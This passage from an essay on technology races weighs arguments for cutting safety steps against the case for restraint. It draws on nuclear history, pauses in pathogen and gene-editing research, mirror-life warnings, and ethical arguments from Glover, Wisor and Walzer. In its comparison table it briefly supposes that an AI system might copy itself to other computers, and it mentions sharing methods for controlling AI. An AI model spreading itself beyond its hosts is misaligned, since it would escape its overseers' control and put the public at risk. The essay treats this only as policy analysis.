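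The atomic monopoly gives some support to the view that a lead in AI would bring little safety. The United States had a four-year lead, offered an agreement from a position of strength, and got neither a treaty nor much safety. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz summarises, concluded from Soviet spying that key ideas would leak even under security as tight as that at Los Alamos. Rival AI teams would then stay close behind, leaving the leader very little time to spend on safety. But a self-improving AI might widen its lead faster than spies could close it, and nuclear history has no comparable case.

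Aschenbrenner's argument is also in tension with the race argument. A country that gets ahead by skipping safety steps must use its lead to do the work it skipped. The lead is useful for safety only if it is longer than that work takes, or if the country gained it in some other way, such as by having more chips or better researchers.

### Three technologies compared

| | Biotechnology | Nuclear weapons | Artificial intelligence |
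|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears an accident | Patients, in gene therapy; anyone, if a pathogen escapes | Mostly workers and people living nearby | So far, outside companies and users; possibly everyone |
| Whether the harm spreads by itself | No, for somatic editing; through descendants, for heritable editing; from person to person, for some pathogens | Fallout drifts but cannot multiply | Possibly, if a system copies itself to other computers |
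| How visible progress is | Patents and many trials are public; weapons work is easy to hide | Tests, large plants and missile silos are hard to hide | Data centres are visible; abilities are hard to measure |
| How lasting a lead is | Often a few years | Four years, for the first bomb | Disputed: it could be brief or permanent |
| Whether others can check promises | Regulators can inspect trials; no treaty body inspects for germ weapons | Mostly, because inspectors can count missiles and measure uranium | Hardly at all so far |

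One lesson from nuclear history also applies to artificial intelligence and biotechnology. A government that hurries because it believes it is in a race should decide in advance what evidence would change its mind, and should keep looking for that evidence. There was a good reason to start the Manhattan Project, but there was no procedure for stopping it when that reason disappeared. American officials who worry about genetically enhanced Chinese soldiers could avoid the same mistake by listing the signs of a real programme and checking for them every year.

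False alarms will probably last longer in biotechnology and AI than in nuclear weapons. Satellite photographs settled the question of the missile gap, but no photograph can show what a virus does or how capable a model is. Missy Cummings, an expert cited by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warns that a country could easily fake progress in AI and lead others to try to match abilities that nobody has. For the same reason, arms control based on counting weapons does not work for biotechnology or AI, which is a large part of why negotiators have made so little progress on inspections for biological weapons.

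The Manhattan Project's check on whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere is only a partial model for biotechnology and AI. It was worth doing because the physicists examined the worst outcome early and in very little time, and a government could do the same before it funds work on a dangerous pathogen. But the physicists could reach an answer from the known behaviour of hot gas. Nobody can calculate from first principles whether an altered virus will spread between people, or whether a very capable AI will behave well outside its tests. Researchers in those fields have to rely on containment and on testing in small steps. Both take time, so a government under pressure will find them harder to protect than a quick calculation.

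Sharing safety knowledge with a rival sometimes works. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised people from setting off a nuclear weapon. Rendall and colleagues want countries to share methods for controlling AI in the same way, since no state gains if its rival loses control. But according to research that Hatz reviews, sharing safety methods for complicated technology requires close cooperation and trust, because each side may reveal something sensitive. Gene therapy is an easier case than nuclear weapons or AI. A report that a high dose of virus killed a patient reveals no military secret, and doctors in every country could use it the same day. Sharing the details of a defence against an engineered germ would be more delicate.

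The stakes of being first are lower in biotechnology. The fear of 1942 was reasonable because an enemy at war with the United States might have gained a weapon that nobody could counter, and Aschenbrenner's case depends on superintelligence giving its owner a similar power. Somatic gene editing offers no such power. The American biotechnology commission's prediction of a "ChatGPT moment" sounds urgent because of the comparison with AI, but a country two years behind on a sickle-cell treatment can still buy it. Engineered pathogens are the closest biotechnology comes to the bomb, and the Soviet Union gained very little from its lead in them.

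## Whether a rival goes ahead when one side holds back

Premise 4 of the race argument is that the rival will run the risk even if we don't. This happened in the 1970s, when the Soviet Union expanded its germ weapons programme after the United States had abandoned its own. But scientists and governments have held back from dangerous work in biotechnology several other times, with different results. The rival's motive matters in each case. Restraint backfires if a rival takes up the work because someone else has stopped, but it gives nothing new to a rival that was already doing the work.

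### The gene-splicing pause

In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, published a letter about recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. They asked colleagues everywhere to put off experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that would put genes from animal viruses into bacteria. They asked for this pause because nobody knew how dangerous the experiments were.

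About 140 people from more than a dozen countries met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide how to resume research after a full pause of seven months. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk, with sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria for the riskier work. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the agreement into rules for the researchers it funds. NIH (2026) did not propose replacing those rules until this August. The new policy would cover all biological hazards and cut paperwork for low-risk research.

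No laboratory openly broke the pause. The Soviet weapons programme continued in secret, but it had begun earlier, so the pause did not prompt it.

The main disadvantage of holding back came later, under the rules. In 1978 several American teams were competing to make human insulin in bacteria. The rules required a maximum-security laboratory for work on the natural human gene, so a Harvard team flew to England to borrow one at Porton Down, a former germ warfare centre. Contamination spoiled the experiment, and the team ended up with the rat insulin gene instead. Genentech, a young Californian company, built its gene from chemicals, which the rules did not cover, and as a private company it did not have to follow them anyway. It announced human insulin that September. Building the gene was hardly reckless, since its makers knew its full sequence. But the Harvard team's restraint benefited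 a company in the same country.

### Pathogen research since 2014

The American government has twice stopped paying for gain-of-function research that could make pathogens more dangerous. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* attributes the first halt, in October 2014, to a series of safety incidents in the government's own laboratories. The pause covered experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful. It stopped 21 projects, ten of which officials later exempted. It ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals. ASPR's *Research Reviews*, from the department's preparedness office, lists only four projects that went through this narrow review, two of which the pause had also covered.

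The pause covered only research funded by the US government. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found about 7,000 papers published between 2000 and mid-2022 on giving pathogens new abilities or removing existing ones. Researchers with American affiliations contributed to roughly half. The count includes experiments that weaken pathogens, so it is a poor measure of how much dangerous work went on abroad, but it does show that an American pause could not have stopped the field. Some work in China continued with American money. NIH staff decided that a grant for coronavirus research in Wuhan fell outside the pause, relying largely on assurances from the organisation that held it, according to emails that the campaign group U.S. Right to Know obtained and reported in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns*. There is no good evidence that any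 state expanded its own work because of the pause.

The second halt began on 5 May 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research. He signed the order a day before an earlier policy on such research was due to take effect, and gave officials 120 days to replace that policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. NIH then gave institutions twelve days to find and report the affected projects, according to Elliott (2025). The replacement policy came out more than ten months after the 120-day deadline.

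That replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bars federal money for work that seeks or seriously risks any of seven outcomes. These include helping a pathogen spread or resist treatment, and bringing back an extinct one. Research that only might lead to one of these outcomes needs approval from an independent panel. Banning privately funded work of this kind would require a new law.

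Most of the known harm has been to tuberculosis research. About 40 projects halted in 2025 remain halted, around half of them on tuberculosis, according to a report on the Chinese site Huxiu. Treatment Action Group, an advocacy organization, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis grants. The American Society for Microbiology complained that NIH had stopped experiments that laboratories had done safely for more than 40 years. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an unlikely source of the next pandemic. Much of the harm seems to come from a vague definition, which officials could fix without giving up the restraint. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks the new policy could prove too permissive or too restrictive, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed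 Reviews*.

The policy counts against the view that rivalry makes restraint impossible. In the White House's 2025 order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, the president promised to balance preventing catastrophe against "driving global leadership in biotechnology". His officials then gave up a whole class of research without waiting for China. They encouraged other countries to stop too, but did not make that a condition.

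It is too early to tell whether anyone has taken up the halted work. China's draft export limits of October 2026 cover gain-of-function platforms, which suggests that Beijing considers its own worth keeping. If so, China would be continuing its existing work, which is weaker evidence for the race argument than a rival rushing to take up work the other side had halted.

### Laws on heritable editing

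Restraint is most widespread in heritable editing. Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, surveyed 106 countries and found relevant policies in 96. Of these, 75 prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and none explicitly permits it. Rules on laboratory research, where nobody implants the embryo, are much less settled. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*, 23 countries prohibit such research, 11 permit it and 56 have no policy.

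China restricts heritable genome editing. Its rules already forbade implanting edited embryos when He Jiankui did so in 2018, and the legislature later made it a crime. In July 2024 China's science ministry issued ethical guidelines that rule out any clinical research on heritable editing for now, but left room to reconsider if scientists resolve the safety problems and society broadly agrees. Officials who feared losing a race to the United States would probably not have issued these guidelines.

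South Africa is harder to classify. In May 2024 its research ethics council published guidelines with a section on conditions for heritable editing research. Françoise Baylis and Katie Hasson, who co-wrote the 2020 survey, protested that autumn that South Africa had become the first country to open the door to heritable editing. They thought the guidelines clashed with a national law against manipulating the genetic material of embryos. Some South African legal scholars read that law as banning only cloning. The guidelines cannot override a statute, so their practical effect depends on how a court would read the law.

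Replying to a critic in *Response to Levrier re*, Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021) explained that they had classified countries by what the policy documents say and had not tried to predict how courts or legislatures might change them. They promised to keep their tables up to date, but any new total will depend on how ambiguous cases like South Africa are classified. No state has yet used such an ambiguity to run a programme.

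Holding back does very little harm here, because all but a few couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have an unaffected child by testing embryos and implanting a healthy one.

### Companies in search of a friendlier country

The push for heritable editing now comes mainly from private companies. At least three American ones announced themselves in 2025: Manhattan Genomics, Preventive and Bootstrap Bio. All began with laboratory research. Preventive raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman of OpenAI, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Its founder said it would not proceed unless it could show that editing was safe.

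American law gives such companies a reason to look abroad. Since the end of 2015, Congress has barred the FDA from considering any application to create a child from an edited embryo, so a company cannot win approval at home, however good its evidence.

Jurisdiction shopping, or choosing a country for its weak rules, has already worked in reproductive medicine. In 2016 John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, announced the birth of a boy who carried DNA from three people, after a procedure that transferred the mother's chromosomes into a donor's egg. His team had transferred the embryo in Mexico, where, he said, there were no rules. Mexico simply hadn't legislated and was not racing the United States to do this.

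An official who hears that "someone will do it anyway" should therefore ask who would do it. If it is a company, allowing the work at home does nothing to beat a foreign power and removes the main obstacle the company faced. Governments can restrain companies in other ways, because their founders, investors and customers usually live in countries with working courts. American law against biological weapons already applies to Americans abroad, and Congress could make a ban on heritable editing apply to them too.

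The rules on pathogens also have a gap for private activity. The 2026 policy asks institutions that receive federal money to report dangerous work that others fund, but it cannot forbid that work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative commentary *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that American rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA have the same gap, which only Congress can close.

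### Mirror life

Proteins, DNA and many other molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms, but none exists. In December 2024, 38 scientists from several countries warned in Science against ever making one, because immune defences depend heavily on the shapes of molecules and might not stop it. They included two Nobel laureates, and some had spent years working towards the technology, as two of them write in Think Global Health. The group thought that making a mirror bacterium might become possible in 10 to 30 years.

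Laboratories have since moved closer to building a mirror-image organism. According to BBC Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that laboratories had already built several of the parts, including enzymes that copy mirror-image genetic material, and that further progress would let more people attempt the whole organism. Some of the best work on those enzymes comes from Ting Zhu's laboratory in China. Zhu has argued against halting research on mirror molecules, which could be used to make long-lasting drugs. The 2024 warning was about whole cells, so it conflicts less with Zhu's position than it seems to.

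In a footnote to its July 2026 policy, the US government lists the creation of mirror organisms as research it will not fund. No country had passed a law against creating them by that September, according to Huxiu, and some scientists think a ban would be premature. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace recommends starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, then regulating the key technologies. Its working group includes researchers from both the United States and China, among them Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University. Nobody is known to be trying to build a mirror cell, in China or elsewhere.

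### Why these cases flatter restraint

People hold back most easily when they expect to gain little by going ahead, and the cases above fit that pattern.

| Work | Gain expected at the time | How long restraint has lasted | Who went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-splicing | Very large: new medicines and a new industry | Seven months, then rules that loosened | Soviet weapons scientists, in secret |
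| Enhancing pathogens | Some knowledge, little to sell | Three years, then again since 2025 | Researchers abroad who were already active |
| Heritable editing | A few families; more if enhancement ever works | Decades in some countries | He Jiankui; companies are preparing |
| Mirror cells | Almost nothing yet | Since 2024 | Nobody known |

The full pause lasted only months in the case where the expected gain was largest, and scientists quickly found a way to resume. The Asilomar meeting was meant to let work resume safely, so the short pause does not make it a failure. But the ban on edited babies does not show that states would also forgo something they badly wanted. *Global Governance of Human Genome Editing* (2021), a review of the rules, predicts that countries will diverge once heritable editing is safe and effective.

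The record is also incomplete, because governments that cheat try to hide it. If the Soviet biological weapons programme had stayed secret, the 1970s would look like a decade of successful restraint. And a rival that doesn't pursue a technology may never have wanted it, so its inaction does not prove that another state's example persuaded it.

There is at least one counterexample. Nine vaccine companies promised in 2020 to wait for phase 3 results, even though they stood to gain billions by being first. But they were companies overseen by the same regulators, and the wait lasted only months. Premise 4 should therefore worry officials more as the prize gets bigger. It is weakest for the projects that most frighten biologists, because those offer hardly any prize.

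### Trading knowledge for restraint

If a rival would otherwise go ahead, a state may be able to offer it something to stop. Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager model one such bargain in *The IAEA Solution* (2022), a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. They had artificial intelligence in mind and mention engineered pathogens only in passing. The pact works like this:

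1. Two states research the same technology, and one is some number of discoveries ahead. Each discovery brings everyday benefits, and any of them could be the breakthrough that ends the race. Research by either state can also cause accidents that hurt both.
2. Under the pact, only the leader does the research. Whenever it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same.
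3. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, both return to racing.

The state that lags behind gets a steady supply of tested knowledge without running the experiments itself. The leader secures the breakthrough, and there are fewer accidents because only one state is experimenting.

Either side may break the pact. A laggard that is close behind would rather try to overtake, and a leader that is far ahead has no reason to share. In one worked example, the pact holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. The laggard breaks it when the gap is one, and the leader breaks it when the gap is three or more. In this example, keeping a discovery to itself gives the leader a payoff 0.45 higher per period than sharing it, while the laggard's accidents would lower the leader's payoff by an average of 0.25 per period. So only the fear of losing the breakthrough makes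 sharing worthwhile for the leader, and that fear fades as the gap grows.

Higher stakes can therefore help make the pact possible. In this example, if a state loses only 1 per period by coming second, instead of 4, the leader will not share, whatever the gap. But very large everyday benefits make the pact impossible, because both states would rather keep researching for themselves.

Paying the laggard to stop racing often works less well than sharing knowledge with it. The laggard falls further behind while it is being paid, so the leader will eventually have no reason to keep paying. The laggard expects this and refuses the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its word.

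Stafford and Trager also consider what happens if either side can cheat in secret. If the laggard can hide its research, the pact still holds when the breakthrough is far off or accidents would do great harm, because the laggard then gains little by cheating. If the leader can hide its discoveries, it can share them on a fixed schedule instead. That arrangement is fragile, because the laggard can't tell a leader that has nothing new to share after bad luck from one that is cheating.

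Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, for example, countries agreed not to build nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers promised help with civilian technology in return. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. However, scholars dispute how far the treaty was really a bargain, and some studies find that countries that received civilian help were more likely to seek weapons.

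That last finding matters in biology, where the same skills serve both purposes even more often. A state could safely offer vaccines, disease surveillance and training in laboratory safety in return for a promise not to enhance pathogens, but offering advanced techniques for engineering microbes would be foolish. The Biological Weapons Convention already includes a loose version of this bargain in its disputed article on peaceful technology. If there were a breakthrough worth racing for, the United States and China might also be too close in biotechnology for the model's pact to hold. Mirror cells offer no such breakthrough, so both sides would give up very little in a plain agreement not to build them.

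### What inspectors could find

Any such agreement depends partly on what each side can see. Biological weapons inspectors can find large buildings, unusual purchases and quantities that don't fit the stated purpose. After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors had far greater powers in Iraq than anyone proposes for the Convention. They visited the main germ weapons factory, which Iraq said made animal feed, and could not prove otherwise. Then they asked foreign suppliers for sales records and found that Iraq had bought tonnes more nutrients for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used. Iraq admitted to an offensive programme in July 1995, after four years of denials.

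The method would miss a small project. A few people in an ordinary laboratory can do research on a dangerous virus without buying anything in bulk, and the same equipment is used for vaccine work. Inspectors cannot see what a scientist intends or what a computer model has designed. The American policy of 2026 does not cover purely computational research unless it involves a foreign institution or person on the government's list of concern.

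Even within one country, checking for dangerous research relies on scientists' honesty. Under the American policy, researchers declare in writing whether their work is dangerous, and the independent panel may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that work is not dangerous. At least three-quarters of false declarations would escape the audit, though a scientist who was caught could lose federal money for five years. A government is unlikely to learn more about a rival's laboratories than about its own.

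Some breaches are easier to detect after they happen. Comparing a child's DNA with the parents' could reveal an edit, if the family agreed to the test. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reports a possible way to detect mirror organisms. This would help to find one that had escaped, but not the people planning to make it.

If a pathogen gets out, scientists can try to trace its source. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, treats that ability as a deterrent in itself. A government that expects to be identified has some reason not to attack. It has less reason to fear blame for an accident if it controls the evidence, as the Soviet government did after the Sverdlovsk release.

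## Whether the risk can be justified

An official can have good grounds for premise 4, since the Soviet Union expanded its germ weapons programme after the United States gave up its own. But even if the rival will run the risk, the official must still explain why this makes the same risk acceptable at home, and why losing would be worse than the added danger (premise 5). Philosophers have debated similar excuses since the 1970s, mostly about weapons.

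### "If I don't, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover opens *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) with the example of a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if his country did no such research, but says someone else will do it if he refuses. This is the replaceability argument, the claim that an act does no harm if someone else would otherwise have done the same.

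Glover says the argument would equally excuse a hired killer, because somebody will always take the work. Few people would accept that, but he finds the argument hard to refute for anyone who, like him, judges acts by their consequences. He doesn't think it helps to ask "what if everyone did that?", because a state that disarmed on those grounds might be the only one to do so, and its rivals could destroy it.

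Glover's own reply is that acts have side effects. A scientist who refuses the job can do something useful instead, and a refusal on principle slightly changes what other scientists regard as respectable. Such effects can reinforce themselves, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. Glover concedes that side effects won't always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job, whereas a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal. In biotechnology, the United States and China are much closer to Russell's position, so a refusal by either could also matter a great deal.

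*The moral problem of worse actors* (Wisor, 2014) gives some support to the argument that a state may take a risk because a worse actor otherwise would. In one example, a captain receives an order to raid a village and thinks the raid is a mistake. If he refuses, a reckless colleague will lead it and kill hundreds of people instead of a handful. Wisor thinks that the captain may be right to lead the raid, although he would still be doing something objectionable and would owe the victims compensation. But Wisor limits this to cases where doing the bad act stops a worse person from doing it. An American laboratory's work does not stop a Chinese laboratory from doing the same work, and both can leak.

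### Why a second laboratory adds risk

Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, distinguishes harms that replace one another from harms that add up. After Hong Kong's police used British tear gas on protesters in 2014, the British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, said the police could have bought it from the United States. If so, the British sale replaced an American one, and the protesters breathed no more gas than they would have anyway. Christensen objects that they may still have suffered an extra harm, the insult of seeing another government treat their safety as unimportant.

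Each additional laboratory adds to the risk of an accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's laboratory has a 1 per cent chance of causing a pandemic, and that a state opens a second laboratory with the same, independent chance. The chance that neither causes one is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01 per cent, so the chance of a pandemic rises from 1 per cent to 1.99 per cent.

More generally, if the rival's laboratory has a chance a of causing a pandemic and the state's own has a chance b, the state's laboratory adds

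b × (1 − a)

If the rival's laboratory has a 1 per cent chance of causing a pandemic, that reduces the risk the state adds by only a hundredth. To halve the added risk, the rival's chance would have to be 50 per cent. Even this calculation favours the replaceability argument, because it treats two pandemics as no worse than one.

The argument for being first works for some dual-use information. If a rival is about to publish a method for making a virus, a state that publishes the same method a week earlier adds only a week of danger. The argument would also work if finishing first made the rival close its laboratory, but an official making this argument would have to show that the rival would do so.

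Glover also has a good reply to an official who might admit that the laboratory adds a risk but call it too small to matter. In his example, 100 bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later they have scruples, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. Similarly, if 100 laboratories each had an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a pandemic, the chance of at least one pandemic would be 63 per cent, even though every director could truthfully call their own laboratory's share small.

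### Weighing the prize against the disaster

Premise 5 is about amounts, so here is an example, again with invented numbers. Cutting a safety step raises a state's chance of winning a race by 20 percentage points, and winning is worth 100 to the state. Cutting the step also adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster whose harm would be 500 to the state and 10,000 to the whole world, including the state.

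The state's expected gain from cutting the step is 0.2 × 100 = 20 and its expected loss is 0.01 × 500 = 5, so a government that counts only its own citizens would cut it. The world's expected loss is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, so a government that counts everyone would keep the step, even if the prize counts in full as a gain to the world, as though the rival lost nothing by coming second. The table keeps that generous assumption and changes one thing at a time.

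| Case | State's expected gain | State's expected loss | World's expected gain | World's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| The disaster harms only the state | 20 | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| The prize is worth 600 | 120 | 5 | 120 | 100 |
| The rival's victory would cost other countries 900 | 20 | 5 | 200 | 100 |
| The rival cuts the same step | 0 | About 10 | 0 | About 200 |

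If the risk is private, the conclusion for the world changes to match the conclusion for the state. Skipping a toxicity study for a gene therapy is an example, although the patients who might die are not usually the people who receive the prize for being first.

If the prize is worth more than 500, the world is also better off if the state cuts the step. In the starting case, the same is true if a rival's victory would cost other countries more than 400, a twenty-fifth of the cost of the disaster. So premise 5 can be true even when the risk is shared. In biotechnology, though, it is hard to name a prize worth that much or a rival's victory that would cost that much, since countries can usually buy or copy what a rival has made.

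In the last row, both states cut safety and neither gains, which is the trap that the race models describe. Each state expected to be better off by 15 but ends up worse off by about 10.

The result also depends on how much cutting the step raises the chance of disaster, which nobody knows well. If it adds four points instead of one, the state's expected loss rises to 20 and its advantage disappears. The philosopher Stephen Stich, in *The Recombinant DNA Debate*, similarly attributed much of the controversy over gene-splicing to facts that nobody yet had, such as how reliable the containment would be. An official who wants to cut a step can nearly always find a defensible estimate that supports doing so. It is safer to work out how high the risk would have to be to change the decision, and then ask whether anyone can rule out a risk that high.

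### What delay costs

Caution can also lead to deaths. In 2015, after Chinese scientists reported the first editing of human embryos, other scientists called for such work to stop. Savulescu, Pugh and colleagues (2015), in *The moral imperative to continue gene editing research on human embryos*, replied that anyone who deliberately holds back life-saving research is responsible for the deaths it could have prevented. They wrote that nearly 8 million children are born each year with a serious birth defect that is at least partly genetic. They argued that testing embryos does little to prevent conditions involving many genes, because a couple would need a vast number of embryos to choose from.

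The 8 million is the most that a mature technology might achieve, so it is a poor guide to the harm a year's delay does now. The ethicists also think it would be "highly unethical" to bring an edited embryo to birth without great confidence that the technique is safe. They defended the Chinese experiment partly because the embryos could never have developed into babies, and partly because the scientists were measuring how often the editor cut in the wrong place. Their argument supports only research that looks for the dangers.

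The harm from delay can still outweigh the benefit of a particular safety step. Suppose a disease kills 100 people a year and an experimental therapy has a 10 per cent chance of saving 60 of them. A toxicity study that delays the therapy by a year loses an expected 6 lives. If the study has a 30 per cent chance of revealing a danger that would otherwise kill two trial patients, it saves an expected 0.6 lives. With these invented numbers, the study loses ten times as many lives as it saves.

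This is a better argument for dropping the study than the race argument, but it leaves out that the study would also help set the dose. If better dosing raised the therapy's chance of success from 10 to 12 per cent, the study would save an extra 1.2 expected lives in each year of use and make up for the delay within five years. The calculation also treats the two trial patients as interchangeable with people the therapy might save later, which medical ethics does not allow.

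### Walzer's supreme emergency

The strongest case for breaking a moral rule in order to win comes from war. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that armies must never deliberately attack civilians, with an exception for what he called a supreme emergency. Bellamy (2004), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, sets out Walzer's two conditions:

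1. The danger must be imminent. It has to be present and real, and leaders must have no other way of fighting and winning. Fear of a future danger is not enough.
2. The danger must be "of an unusual and horrifying kind", such as massacre on a large scale. Most wars are about relative gains and don't qualify.

Walzer's example is Britain's bombing of German cities. He thought Britain could justify it from 1940, when it seemed to be facing the Nazis alone, until 1942, when the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war and Germany had begun to lose battles. After that he thought the bombing was wrong. He regarded it as a moral tragedy even when he thought it justified, and he approved of the government's refusal to honour the head of Bomber Command after the war.

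Bellamy rejects Walzer's exception. Walzer describes the immunity of civilians as a fundamental right and then lets the survival of a community override it, which Bellamy finds inconsistent. He adds that Britain had help from Australia, Canada and India in 1940 and could have attacked military targets instead of civilians. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, defends Walzer by arguing that the exception is very narrow and covers only a country that is fighting a just war and faces an imminent and morally disastrous defeat. *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* raises the question of whether an enemy could use the same exception. If Washington may skip safety steps because it fears Chinese dominance, Beijing may presumably do the same because it fears American dominance.

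Even on Walzer's view, the race in biotechnology does not come close to a supreme emergency. The American biotechnology commission warns that the United States could lose its leadership within years, which is a future danger and mostly one of falling behind rivals. The fear in 1942 of a German atomic bomb came much closer to a supreme emergency. Walzer's time limit also fits that case, because the emergency ended when intelligence officers learned that Germany had no serious programme.

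Walzer's exception might apply if an enemy were about to release an engineered germ. A government might then give volunteers a vaccine before the phase 3 trial, but it would hardly need the exception to do so, because the people taking the risk would be the ones the germ threatened. It would need the exception to run a dangerous experiment that could start a pandemic in neutral countries. It would then have to show that it had no other defence, though most governments have several.

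### What patients and strangers have agreed to

During the Second World War, Nazi doctors experimented on prisoners for the German armed forces, and some later pleaded wartime necessity. The American judges who convicted them drew up ten principles for research on people, *The Nuremberg Code* (1949). Under the code, voluntary consent is "absolutely essential", and the person must know the hazards that the researchers can reasonably expect. Researchers must base the experiment on earlier results in animals, and must not start if they have reason to expect death or disabling injury, except perhaps when they are also experimenting on themselves. The risk may never exceed what the "humanitarian importance" of the problem warrants. A country's rank in the number of clinical trials doesn't have humanitarian importance in the way that curing a child's disease does.

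Under the Declaration of Helsinki, the medical profession's own guidance, the search for knowledge can never take precedence over the rights and interests of the people in a trial. The World Medical Association first adopted the Declaration in 1964, and in 2024 it added a paragraph stating that these principles still apply in a public health emergency, however urgent the need for new treatments (Reiter, 2024, *DoH2013 vs DoH2024*). A trade rivalry is a weaker reason than a pandemic to set the principles aside, so they apply there too.

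A government may fund a trial because it wants to beat a rival, but patients must have reasons to join that would be good even if the rival did not exist, and they must be free to refuse.

It is less clear whether consent can make any private risk acceptable. Segal and Wendler (2024), in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*, point out that research regulations around the world set no upper limit on the risks consenting adults may take. Most review committees still regard some risks as too high. The usual defence of this view is that a disaster would damage public trust in research. Segal and Wendler find this inadequate because it would not apply if the public never found out, so they look for a reason that does not depend on public reaction.

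In practice, consent often fails before anyone reaches that limit. The parents in the Shanghai trial signed without knowing what the monkey study had shown, so they did not agree to the risk their daughter ran. She was six, and a child cannot consent, so the risk has to be justified another way, usually by the benefit to that child. *Does benefit justify research with children?* treats this as part of the larger question of when one person may impose a risk on another. Moral philosophers have written surprisingly little about that question, and far more about causing harm.

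In human infection studies, researchers deliberately infect volunteers, who could pass the disease to people who have not agreed to the risk. *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* notes that American rules set no specific limit on the risk to people outside the study and do not require their consent. It cites Holly Fernandez Lynch's point that this is hard to reconcile with the moral equality of volunteers and bystanders. Some ethicists want researchers to consult people living nearby. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* describes another approach, which is to isolate volunteers while they are contagious to bring the risk to others close to zero.

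Nobody can ask the whole world's permission for an experiment on a virus that might cause a pandemic. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, therefore apply the Nuremberg principles to such research. They accept an experiment only if its humanitarian benefits outweigh the risk and no safer method could provide them. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of the dispute, notes that Lipsitch and his co-authors know the Nuremberg Code was meant for research on human subjects but think the reasons behind it apply to risky research in general. A dangerous experiment should be compared with the best safer one, and only its extra benefit should count in its favour. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, criticises American funding rules for neglecting how quite different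 experiments can serve the same values. A government that wants protection from influenza, for example, could compare research that makes a virus more contagious with research that improves a vaccine.

If a safer experiment would take so long that a rival finished first, the two countries in the race may have a reason to run the riskier one. That doesn't give people in Peru or Kenya a reason to accept the risk, since they would be exposed to a pandemic but wouldn't share the benefits of winning.

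### Acting on an unproved belief

Governments are rarely certain that a rival is racing them. Wisor suggests giving less weight to what a worse actor might do as the prediction becomes less certain, without ignoring it. In the starting case above, let r be the probability that the race is real, and suppose cutting the step gains nothing if it isn't. The state's expected gain is then r × 20, which exceeds its expected loss of 5 only if r is above one in four. For the world, the expected loss exceeds the expected gain even if the race is certain.

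The formula leaves out the chance that cutting the step provokes the rival into racing.

How strong a government's evidence needs to be should also depend on who would bear the consequences of a mistake. In 1942 a mistake about the German bomb would mostly have wasted money. Wrongly dropping a toxicity study could kill a patient, and wrongly enhancing a virus could kill people in any country. A newspaper report about a foreign laboratory isn't enough evidence for either decision.

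Christensen asks similar questions about arms sales, and thinks an exporter should presume that weapons sold to an oppressive government will do harm unless the exporter finds evidence to the contrary. In his view, the exporter can claim that its sales make no difference only if other sellers could supply the same weapons in the same quantities, at the same time and for the same price. Britain has sometimes issued open arms export licences with no limit on quantity, and Christensen observes that a government that doesn't know how much it has allowed cannot make this claim.

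The adviser in the gene therapy example would need the same kind of detail about the rival's therapy and the cause of the delay. A general waiver for any project that officials label strategic would have the same fault as an open arms licence, because nobody would have to find out these details about each therapy.

### Accepting a risk and refusing to look

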